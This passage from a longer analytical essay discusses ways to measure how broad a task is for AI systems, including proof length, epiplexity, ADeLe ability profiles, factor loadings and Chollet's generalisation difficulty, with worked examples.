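Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems as the original, so the length of the shortest known proof fell by a factor of about 230 in five days while the task stayed the same. Any known solution gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, and the bound from the original proof was evidently very loose. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a post by Alpöge: "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." Even the new figures may be far from the minimum. Volunteers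 merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition within two days and hardly shortened it, but Dehaye thinks this effort is stuck and needs a bigger idea.

Comparing upper bounds for two tasks can therefore be very misleading. Anthropic also has a mostly machine-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had about 13 million lines in August. Until 25 November, this proof was shorter than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Since then, it has been about 170 times as long, largely because nobody has yet rewritten it as thoroughly as the Riemann proof.

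The length also depends on what the solver already has. According to Jay, the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original proof. The rest builds tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. With those tools in the library, the original would have needed roughly 1.2 million lines. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives human experts the gist, though not a proof, in three sentences that mention theta lifts and Galois representations without explaining them. Rubinstein's draft guide for mathematicians has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

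These are all lengths of an answer, not of something that can find the answer. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* considers a task whose only instance is to divide 1252 by 626. The shortest solution is a program that just prints "2" and can't divide. Similarly, a file containing a finished proof would "solve" the Riemann hypothesis. The reference task rules this out by giving the solver no existing proof.

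Another short program gets around that rule by going through every possible text in order of length, running the proof checker on each, and stopping at the first one the checker accepts. This program would contain little more than the checker and the statement, and it would eventually prove any theorem that has a proof. By plain Kolmogorov complexity, proving the Riemann hypothesis is therefore hardly more demanding than proving any other provable statement of the same length.

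Levin's version avoids this result. If the shortest proof has $\ell$ bits, the search goes through about $2^\ell$ texts, so the logarithm of its running time adds about $\ell$ bits, as much as storing the proof would. Even for a 300-bit proof, the search would take about $10^{90}$ attempts, far too many for the ten-year time limit.

### Why the shortest length is out of reach

No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program does, and no method can always distinguish a program that never stops from one that is just slow. Levin's version is computable in principle because it counts running time as well as length, which limits how long each candidate is worth running. In practice, the search would take far too long for any task of interest.

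Lower bounds are just as hard to get. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, no formal system can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, which depends on the system, even though nearly all strings are about as complex as their length allows. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So if the task is to recite a certain text, and the shortest known program for it has a million bits, nobody can expect to prove that a program of ten thousand bits wouldn't do.

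The choice of language is also a problem, because it can change a length by a constant that may be larger than the differences people care about. For example, moving a proof from Lean with Mathlib to Lean without it could mean adding as much as all of Mathlib to the proof. Jay describes the original proof as about seven times the size of Mathlib, which implies that Mathlib has roughly 2.5 million lines, more than 30 times the length of the compact proof.

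Changing the language is certain to preserve the order of two tasks only if their lengths differ by more than twice the constant, which in this example could be five million lines. Theorists can often ignore the constant because they study strings that grow without limit, but the tasks in a dispute about breadth have a fixed size.

### Long but narrow, short but general

Even if all these lengths were known exactly, they wouldn't measure breadth. One task in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* is to recite a long text that never changes. If the text is a billion random digits, the shortest solution is about 3.3 billion bits long, yet the task requires only storage. If the solver sees the text after its first attempt, the solution can be very short, because "copy what you saw last time" is then an adequate policy.

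A short solution can still be general. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* also describes a policy that tries every possible program for as many trials as necessary and then keeps using the best. The policy would fit on a page, and it is about as general as a solver can be, because given unlimited trials it could learn any task that some program can do. It is too slow to be useful in practice.

The length of a task's description is no better as a measure of its breadth. Hernández-Orallo points out that two tasks with very similar descriptions can need very different policies, and that one general policy can handle two tasks whose descriptions have little in common.

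A more promising idea from the same work is to look at what happens when we mix two tasks, tossing a coin before each trial to decide which one the solver gets. If the mixture is no more difficult than the first task alone, the first task *covers* the second, as ordinary addition covers adding zero. A task that covers many others might then count as broad. Hernández-Orallo also defines a distance between two tasks:

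$$d(\mu_1,\mu_2) = 2\hbar\big(\tfrac12\mu_1 \oplus \tfrac12\mu_2\big) - \hbar(\mu_1) - \hbar(\mu_2)$$

where $\hbar$ is difficulty and $\oplus$ stands for mixing. The distance between a task and itself is zero.

Random texts are a problem for this measure too. Suppose difficulty is the length of the shortest flawless solution, and the two tasks are to recite two unrelated random texts of a million bits each. The mixture's shortest solution is about two million bits long, so the distance between the tasks is $2 \times 2 - 1 - 1 = 2$ million bits. This is the largest distance possible for tasks of their length, though both require only storage. Hernández-Orallo left the formal definition of breadth for later work, and conceded that task breadth might turn out to be "not a meaningful notion".

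### Counting only what can be learned

Random text would cause less trouble if the measure counted only structure, meaning patterns that somebody could learn and use. Finzi and colleagues propose such a measure, *epiplexity* (from "epistemic complexity"), for an observer with limited computing time. They look for the model that gives the shortest total description of some data $X$, counting both the model and the surprises that it leaves:

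$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\,\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within time $T$. The epiplexity $S_T$ is the length of the best such program, and the time-bounded entropy $H_T$ is what remains unpredictable. For random digits, the best model assigns every digit the same probability. A very short program can do this, so the epiplexity is close to zero however many digits there are. For English prose, a model that includes grammar and common phrases is longer, but given enough text, it shortens the encoding of the text by more bits than it adds to the program.

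The time limit makes a large difference. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. The sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity because the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce it. But an observer without the seed or enormous computing time can't distinguish it from a random sequence. Finzi and colleagues prove that for such an observer, the sequence has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum entropy.

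The self-taught game player AlphaZero shows the reverse. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both short, so classical theory implies that the trained networks contain almost no information. Yet the networks are large and play better than any human. A player with unlimited time could work out the best moves from the rules alone, but a player with limited time has to learn patterns. Epiplexity is meant to count those patterns.

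Researchers can estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run. They plot the model's loss, which is its average surprise per symbol, and take the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from five bits per symbol to three over the first million symbols and then stays there. The region is a triangle with area ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, so the estimate is a million bits. Finzi and colleagues call this a heuristic and also give a more rigorous method in which one network learns from another.

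The conditional version is the relevant one for most tasks because it counts only the structure needed to predict one thing from another. Transcription, for example, requires learning to predict the words from the sound, but not to produce the sound.

Epiplexity handles the random text well, but chess is still a problem. Playing chess well seems to require a lot of learnable structure, at least for a player who can't search very far ahead, but Deep Blue showed that the game is narrow. Epiplexity adds up all the structure in a task, regardless of how many kinds there are. It also doesn't indicate which other tasks the structure would help with, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. It is a good candidate for measuring how much there is to learn in a task, which is different from how broad the task is.

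### Adapting a model with thirteen numbers

AI developers seldom train a system for a task from nothing. They usually start with a pretrained model and adapt it, so what they see is the conditional length, meaning how much they have to add to what the model already has. (Chollet builds a measure of novelty on conditional complexity, which the section on novelty takes up.)

The solution's length can be tiny if we count only what is added to an already trained model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained just 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes. Each new parameter shifts a large set of the model's weights at once, in a fixed pattern built partly from random matrices. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of school-level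 mathematics word problems, the model solved 91 per cent of the test problems.

It is less clear how much of that was improvement, because the untrained model scores 76 per cent in one comparison and 88.2 per cent in another. The results on a wider set of six mathematics tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, training 196 raised it to 53.2, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2.

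The training method mattered a great deal. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, the model reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation has to learn every detail of each solution, relevant or not, whereas a reward carries only a few bits, all of them about success. So the size of an adapter, like the length of a proof, is only an upper bound on the length needed, and a better method may lower it.

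It would be wrong to conclude that word problems are a 26-byte task. The 26 bytes solve nothing without the model, which takes up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 600 million times as much. The length of the complete solution obeys

$$K(\text{solution}) \le K(\text{model}) + K(\text{adapter} \mid \text{model}) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant for combining the two. Morris and colleagues offer the theory that the model already has the necessary knowledge and needs to change only its style, for example by writing longer answers. Somebody who tells a trilingual colleague to "put this in Polish" has given a four-word instruction, but translation requires far more than those four words. The first term is an overestimate too, because the model also contains a great deal that has nothing to do with arithmetic.

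Another reason not to use adapter size as a measure of breadth is that it depends on how close a task is to what a particular model can already do. In the experiments, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, so by this measure word problems would become narrower each time a company trained a larger model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Meta's Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether adapter size measures this closeness for other kinds of task.

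### The lengths of the other reference tasks

The instruction for transcription is short, but the standard of success is long, because no brief formula determines which words a recording contains. In practice, a specification has to include recordings with correct transcripts, or people who can judge the output. The solution gets longer as the tolerance for errors gets stricter, because the solver needs to know more surnames and drug names. Some of that length is storage, much like the random digits, since a list of a million surnames is long but not hard to use. The rest is knowledge of which word makes sense in context. A total in bits doesn't separate the two, though the conditional version of epiplexity would at least discount the part that is noise.

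"Drive from New York to San Francisco" is also a short sentence, but the requirement to break no traffic law adds the laws of about a dozen states to the description. If the road were always empty and the car always responded the same way, a long, fixed list of steering and pedal movements would be a solution, and following it would take no more competence than reciting a text. Weather and other traffic make such a list useless, so the solver needs rules that respond to what happens. These rules could be shorter than the list but require much more competence. The maps come with the task, so they don't add to the length of the solution.

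The lengths are least certain for alignment research. Human specialists do this work, but nobody can write a specialist down as a program, so there is no upper bound on the solution's length like the one the Lean proofs provide. The description's length is also uncertain. "Make AI systems do what people intend" is a short description only for a reader who already knows a lot about what people intend. A full description would have to include how the outside specialists decide that a result holds up, and it might be as long as a solution. A small program can recognise a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if it is unable to find one, but nobody has yet written a program that can recognise correct alignment research in the same way.

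## Listing the abilities a task requires

A demand profile gives a separate level for each ability a task requires, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people. By this measure, a task is broad if it requires many abilities. A length in bits instead combines everything a solver has to know into a single total, regardless of how many kinds of competence that involves.

### How ADeLe assigns demand levels

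The most developed system of demand profiles is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for mental abilities: attention, understanding language, expressing ideas, forming concepts, modelling other minds, logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning, and three kinds of metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). Five are for knowledge, from everyday facts to the formal sciences. The last two are for atypicality, a sign of novelty, and volume, which grows with the time a competent person would need. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

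Volume is useful because it separates long tasks from demanding ones. An exercise with ten simple additions that must all be right is harder than a single addition, but it requires no more quantitative ability.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three examples for each level. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

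In principle, an instance is at level $l$ if a sample of $10^l$ people would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who gets it right. At level 3, about three people in a thousand would get it right. The Sally-Anne test is hard to reconcile with this definition, since most five-year-olds pass it. In practice, an instance's level depends on the rubric's wording and examples.

The language model GPT-4o rates each test instance against a rubric and returns a level. Zhou and colleagues applied all 18 rubrics to 16,108 instances of 63 tasks from 20 existing benchmarks (standard test sets for AI), which produced 289,944 ratings.

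To check the rubrics, five people also rated a sample of instances. Their agreement was measured with $r_{WG}$, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales. The five then settled on a consensus rating for each instance, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues found agreement of 0.83 for another large model, DeepSeek-V3, and 0.74 for a much smaller one.

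Some of this agreement was easy to reach. Most of the benchmarks don't require modelling other minds, for example, and raters can see that at a glance. The raters also all used the same rubrics, so their agreement shows that the rubrics are clear but doesn't show that they describe the abilities a machine needs.

### Ability profiles and predictions of success

The same scales can also describe a solver's abilities. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on all the instances and calculated how often each model succeeded at each level of each ability. Most instances require several abilities, so a failure could be due to any of them. To reduce this problem, they counted an instance towards a given level of an ability only if none of its other demands were above that level. They then fitted a falling curve to the success rates.

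The model's ability is the area under the curve, much as capability is in the 2021 generality metric. It is also roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Unlike an average score, ability doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard instances. The model got 62 per cent of the relevant instances right, and copying the level-5 instances 500 times would bring that score below 40 per cent but leave the ability at 4.3.

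In these profiles, larger models did better on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds. That last result depends on only about 300 instances.

If the demand levels describe something real, they should predict which instances a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model, with the demand levels as its only input. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The average across models, weighted towards the stronger ones, was 0.84 for new instances of familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks.

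Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a general-audience summary of the research, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

For breadth, the most relevant comparison is between the full list and a single rating of difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o only how difficult each instance was, predictions from that rating scored 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on unfamiliar material. Predictions from the full list scored higher, so the kinds of ability an instance requires matter as well as its overall difficulty. However, three items on the list (atypicality, volume and guessability) are not abilities, and predictions from those three alone scored 0.74 on familiar tasks. The rest of the list still scored 0.83.

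ADeLe rates individual instances, and the profile of the whole task can depend on how we combine those ratings. Suppose half of a task's instances require only logic at level 4, and the other half require only modelling other minds at level 4. The average is level 2 for each ability, which describes none of the instances. If a solver must handle every instance, it needs both abilities at level 4, so the profile should use the highest level of each ability that any instance requires. If some failures are allowed, the solver can skip the most demanding instances, and the required levels fall.

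### Applying profiles to work

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. They started with their own list of 18 abilities, including working memory, planning and empathy. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then rated about 19,500 benchmark instances on each ability. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for two of the abilities, one of which was remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because demanding instances tended to require many abilities at once.

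| Group of abilities | Share of instances that require it | Share of those at level 1 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 100% | 97% |
| Integrating information and cognitive control | 100% | 84% |
| Factual memory | 99% | 83% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 94% | 89% |
| Reasoning about causes and tools | 92% | 93% |
| Memory for events | 50% | 94% |
| Social understanding | 42% | 92% |
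| Keeping track of unseen objects | 36% | 87% |

Every instance required language, but nearly always at a low level. If we count every ability with a level above zero, almost any instance in this collection will seem to need at least five of the eight groups, so the count is informative only if we set a minimum level. The instances were also mostly text, so the result for language partly reflects how people write tests and doesn't show that all work depends on language.

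The researchers surveyed employees about workplace tasks rather than measuring the tasks' demand levels. Each of the 410 employees picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by choosing five abilities and dividing 100 points among them. Planning, language, factual memory, working memory and procedural memory got the most points for nearly every activity. The activities differed mostly in secondary abilities, such as social understanding for building rapport.

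We can't use this survey to determine which activities are broader. Each employee had to name exactly five abilities for every activity, so the count would be the same for checking stock as for managing people. An ability's importance also differs from the level required. Reading labels may be essential to a warehouse job but require only basic literacy. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation and suggest rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmarks.

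### Turning a profile into one number

To rank tasks by breadth, we have to reduce each profile to a single number. One way is to count the abilities that the task requires at level 3 or more. Another is to calculate an effective number of abilities from the entropy of the profile, as the Vendi score does for situations. If $d_i$ is the level of ability $i$, the two scores are

$$C_3 = \#\{\,i : d_i \ge 3\,\}, \qquad N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

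Here $p_i$ is an ability's share of the total demand. $N$ is 1 if a single ability accounts for all the demand, and equals the number of abilities if they share the demand equally.

These three profiles are invented, and each covers four abilities:

| Profile | Abilities at level 3 or more | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| (5, 2, 2, 2) | 1 | 3.6 |

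Which of the first two profiles is broader depends on the score. The first could describe a very hard calculation, and the second an ordinary office job. The calculation is broader by the count, because the office job requires no ability at level 3 or above, but the office job is four times as broad by the effective number.

The effective number seems closer to what people mean by breadth, but it has a serious flaw, because adding to a task's demands can lower it. The third profile requires everything the second does and more of one ability, yet its effective number is lower. The flaw gets worse if each level stands for a constant multiple of the one below, as in Prunty and colleagues' model, where the multiple is about 2.7. Replacing the levels with those quantities lowers the third profile's effective number from 3.6 to 1.7.

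The count never falls when demands rise, but it depends on the cut-off level, so it is safer to report counts at several levels. For levels 1 to 5, the calculation scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the office job scores 4, 4, 0, 0, 0. The office job needs more abilities, while the calculation needs one ability at a higher level.

### Disabling parts of a model

Rubrics depend on someone's judgement of what an instance requires. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, instead damage a model and see what it can no longer do. They chose ten abilities and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. With those questions, they estimated which of the tested model's parameters mattered most for each ability. They then set the top 1.024 per cent of the parameters in certain layers to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The impact of an ability on a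 benchmark is

$$\text{impact} = \frac{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $P$ is the share of correct answers. Suppose the intact model gets 85 per cent on a test where guessing gets 25, and the damaged model gets 55. The impact is 30/60, or 0.5, so the damage removed half of the model's advantage over guessing.

In the main experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every benchmark depended on more than one ability, and the mixture often differed from what the benchmark's name suggests. The school word problems in GSM8K depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding how things in a passage relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Some impacts were negative, meaning the model did better after the damage.

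The results describe how one model does a benchmark, and another model might do it differently. If damaging certain parameters greatly hurts performance, that shows only that this model relied on them. A small effect can be better evidence about the task, because a model that succeeds without an ability shows that the task doesn't require it. But this conclusion holds only if the damage removed the ability, and the model may have kept a second copy elsewhere.

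### Loadings on a general factor

Psychologists have a much older way to connect a test with general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining such correlations, can summarise this tendency as a single general factor, $g$. A test's loading, $\lambda$, is its correlation with that factor. With all quantities on a standard scale, a person's score is

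$$x = \lambda g + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,u$$

where $u$ stands for everything else that affects the score, including luck. A loading of 0.8 means that the general factor accounts for 64 per cent of the differences between people's scores.

A test can have a high loading on $g$ without being broad. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people look at a grid of shapes and choose the piece that completes the pattern. Every question is the same kind of puzzle, yet psychologists have long used the test as a good measure of $g$. Its loading is high because people who solve these puzzles tend to do well on other tests, which can happen even if the puzzles don't require the abilities those tests measure. A program could be good at the puzzles without being able to do anything else.

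A broad task can also have a low loading. Looking after a neighbour's children for an evening is fairly broad, but nearly all adults manage it. If everyone passes, the scores don't differ, so they can't correlate with anything.

A loading therefore depends on who takes the test. In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis won't detect an ability that all the AI models in a study share or all lack. The team thinks this is one reason studies of language models find different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, Ilić found one in the same year, and Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, found two in 2025. The choice of benchmarks is another likely reason, since Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

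### Counting acts instead of abilities

In *Task Complexity* (1986), the organisational researcher Robert Wood proposed a way to analyse tasks without a list of mental abilities. He divided complexity into three parts. Component complexity depends on how many distinct acts a task has and how many pieces of information each act uses. Coordinative complexity depends on how the acts relate to each other, for example which must come first. Dynamic complexity depends on how much the acts, information and relationships change during the work.

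If a cook makes three dishes, each dish takes four distinct acts, and each act uses two pieces of information, the component complexity is 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. This is the same whether the cook makes the dishes on three evenings or serves them together. Serving them together increases the coordinative complexity, because the cook has to time each dish around the others. If guests keep changing their orders, the dynamic complexity rises too.

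Wood counts distinct acts, so repeating an act does not make a task more complex. Counting vehicles at a junction for a year is still a simple task by this measure. But a list of acts describes only one way of doing a task. For example, heating a microwave meal takes fewer acts than cooking from scratch, though either may satisfy dinner guests.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) propose a common scale of complexity for AI agents' tasks and define an agent's autonomy by how well it performs as complexity rises. They also used a language model to match 43 benchmarks to the work activities in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The model agreed with human annotators on about 89 per cent of a sample of skills.

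The most detailed list has 41 skills, such as getting information and working with computers. WebShop, a benchmark for online shopping, has 12,251 instances but covers only about 5 of these skills, while GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, has 220 instances and covers about 24. Counting skills is therefore a useful check on counting instances, which would make WebShop look more than fifty times as broad as GDPval. All the benchmarks together cover 85 per cent of the skill categories, though two skills account for much of the testing.

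### Lists that come from human psychology

Most of these lists started as theories of the human mind. Kim and colleagues based theirs on a standard model of human abilities. ADeLe also draws on research on animals and AI, and leaves out working memory and processing speed because these reveal little about machines. But even a careful list may describe how people do a task rather than what the task requires. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem. They note that human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, whereas AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. A rubric could make the same mistake with chess by rating it high for planning and concept formation.

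ADeLe's human-based ratings did help to predict what machines could do, but the machines were all language models, which learn from human writing and may resemble us more than Deep Blue does. I think it is best to treat a human-based profile as a first draft. If some solver meets the standard with less of an ability than the profile lists, the level for that ability should come down.

Even this correction can go too far. Zhou and colleagues describe abilities that can replace each other, such as recognising a person by face or by voice. One solver may recognise the person without sight and another without hearing. Removing both abilities from the profile would suggest that a solver needs neither. A simple list of levels can't express that the task requires one or the other.

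### How finely to divide abilities

A count of abilities also depends on how finely the list divides them. ADeLe's detailed list has five kinds of knowledge, while its shorter list combines them into one. Suppose task A requires only natural, social and formal science, and task B requires only spatial reasoning and modelling other minds, all at level 3. Task A is broader on the detailed list, where it requires three abilities and task B requires two, but task B is broader on the shorter list, where task A requires only one.

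The evidence doesn't show which list is correct. Zhou and colleagues' predictions for familiar tasks scored 0.84 with all 19 numbers, 0.83 with 11 broader ones and 0.81 with the six most useful. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ADeLe scales to choose small sets of test instances, keeps 16 of the scales and drops atypicality and volume. Dropping those two also makes sense for measuring breadth, since neither is an ability.

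Prunty and colleagues merged abilities that usually occur together, but they point out that two abilities can occur together without being alike. If a collection contained only word problems, reading and arithmetic would always appear together, and a method based on correlation would merge them. When comparing two tasks, it is better to fix one list of abilities in advance and then check whether the ranking stays the same with a coarser list and a finer one. If the ranking changes, as it does for tasks A and B, neither task is clearly broader.

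### Having abilities and combining them

A solver may have every ability listed for a task and still fail to use them together. For example, a driver who is good at reading maps and at handling a car may miss a turning when doing both in heavy traffic.

The formulas that link profiles to success mostly leave this out. Prunty and colleagues subtract the demand from the solver's level for each ability and then combine the differences. Their formula can be set anywhere from an average, where a strength can make up for a weakness, to a rule where only the weakest ability matters. They chose a setting in between because it worked best at recovering the known abilities of simulated agents, which doesn't show that real tasks work this way. Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average, which predicted success about equally well, with AUROC between 0.74 and 0.76.

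In both approaches, a solver whose abilities all comfortably exceed the demands should usually succeed, so neither can represent a solver that fails only because it can't coordinate its abilities. ADeLe's metacognition scales come closest to measuring coordination, since they include picking out relevant information and managing several lines of thought. Wood's coordinative complexity measures it more directly and would be useful to report next to a demand profile. Two tasks with identical profiles could then differ in breadth if one requires the abilities one at a time and the other all at once.

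### Rough profiles of the reference tasks

The levels below are rough judgements, not the results of a study. They follow Prunty and colleagues' guideline that most adults could meet a level-1 demand and only a small minority could meet a level-5 one. The abilities are ADeLe's broad groups, plus a row for sight and hearing, which ADeLe lacks because its current version covers only text. Transcription has two columns, one allowing 10 per cent of words to be wrong and the other 0.1 per cent.

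| Ability | Transcription, 10% | Transcription, 0.1% | Driving | Riemann hypothesis | Alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sight or hearing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Language | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forming concepts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Metacognition | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Logic and quantities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
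| Space and physical objects | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Abilities at level 3 or more** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| **Effective number** | 4.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Transcription becomes broader on both scores as the tolerance gets stricter. Alignment research is high on both, but its levels are the least certain because a rubric can only be used to rate problems that somebody has already stated.

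Proving the Riemann hypothesis was the narrowest task when we counted situations, but here it requires four abilities at a very high level. But these abilities are all closely related to mathematics, so a coarser list might count them as one or two. The levels also describe what a human mathematician would need.

The two scores differ most for driving. It has the highest effective number of the four tasks, but no ability reaches level 3, so its count is zero. The scales compare people with each other, so abilities that most adults have, such as seeing the road, judging distances and guessing what a cyclist is about to do, fall below level 3. Machines don't start with these abilities, and Prunty and colleagues point out that perceiving and acting in visually complex surroundings seems elementary to people but remains fragile in otherwise capable AI systems. So for driving, the count at level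 3 leaves out the abilities that may be hardest to build.

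## Measuring how much of a task is new to the solver

What a task demands of a solver depends partly on what the solver has already encountered. An adult learning to drive, for example, already has abilities that a machine may have to learn. *Out-of-distribution demand* is how far a task requires a solver to go beyond its training or experience. It matters for breadth because a system can handle familiar situations with a stock of specific responses, but it needs knowledge or methods that transfer to handle unfamiliar ones.

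### Generalisation difficulty

The best-known definition is Chollet's, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and it compares two programs. One is the shortest program that does the whole task well enough. The other is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the first program that someone who had the second would still need to write:

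$$GD_{T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{H(\mathit{Sol}_T^{\theta} \mid \mathit{TrainSol}_{T,C}^{opt})}{H(\mathit{Sol}_T^{\theta})}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\theta$ is the level of skill it requires, and $C$ is the curriculum, the sequence of training cases and the feedback on them. $\mathit{Sol}$ is the shortest program for the whole task, and $\mathit{TrainSol}$ is the shortest for the training cases. $H$ is Chollet's symbol for Kolmogorov complexity. His verbal definition describes the share that the training solution "explains", but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, and he uses the measure in that second sense.

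Suppose a ticket machine at a swimming pool has to charge the right price. All its training cases fall on weekdays, but the task includes weekends, when different pricing rules apply. The shortest program for the whole task is 1,000 bits long, and turning the shortest weekday program into that program takes 300 bits. The generalisation difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3. If weekend prices followed the weekday rules, it would be zero, even if many of the customers were new.

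The simplest rule that fits past cases can fail on new ones, as a small example from Chollet shows. A program has to label points on a line as true or false. The training points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true, and the shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". This rule mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75. The shortest training solution leaves out whatever the training cases didn't need, and some of that may be useful later. Chollet remarks that this is why children's education includes games and knowledge with no obvious connection to what they need at the time.

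As a measure of breadth, the formula has two weaknesses. First, it gives a proportion, so a ten-bit solution with nine bits missing scores 0.9 and a million-bit solution with 100,000 bits missing scores 0.1. Reporting the missing length as well is therefore better. Second, it gives the same weight to information a solver could work out and information it could only be told. If the pool's manager picked the weekend prices at random, the 300 missing bits are a price list that no solver could work out, however intelligent. If the prices follow from a notice on the wall about families and pensioners, a solver could work them out by reading and reasoning. The difficulty is 0.3 in both cases, but only the second task requires more general competence.

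### What the developer built in

The first formula ignores what the machine contained before training. Chollet's *developer-aware* version adds the system's initial state, $IS_{t=0}$, to what we may use for free:

$$GD_{IS,T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{H(\mathit{Sol}_T^{\theta} \mid \mathit{TrainSol}_{T,C}^{opt},\, IS_{t=0})}{H(\mathit{Sol}_T^{\theta})}$$

If the manufacturer has already installed a calendar and the usual weekend discounts, and these save 200 of the 300 missing bits, the developer-aware difficulty falls to 0.1. The customers and prices are the same as before, but a programmer has anticipated most of what the solver needs for the weekend.

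Chollet wanted this version because he was measuring learners, and a system shouldn't get credit for generalising when its designers supplied the answer. For a large language model, the initial state includes everything it learned in pretraining, so the developer-aware difficulty of a school word problem may be close to zero. Both versions depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real task.

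### How much information the training data leaves out

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposed a related quantity that they could estimate. Many rules fit any given set of training cases, and most of them fail on new ones, so the learner's inductive bias has to steer it towards a rule that works. *Inductive bias complexity* is the amount of information the bias has to supply:

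$$\tilde I = -\log_2 \Pr\big(\text{error on new cases} \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{the rule fits the training cases}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error the task allows. If 1,024 equally likely rules fit the training cases and only one of them also works on new cases, the bias has to supply ten bits. If eight of them work, it has to supply seven.

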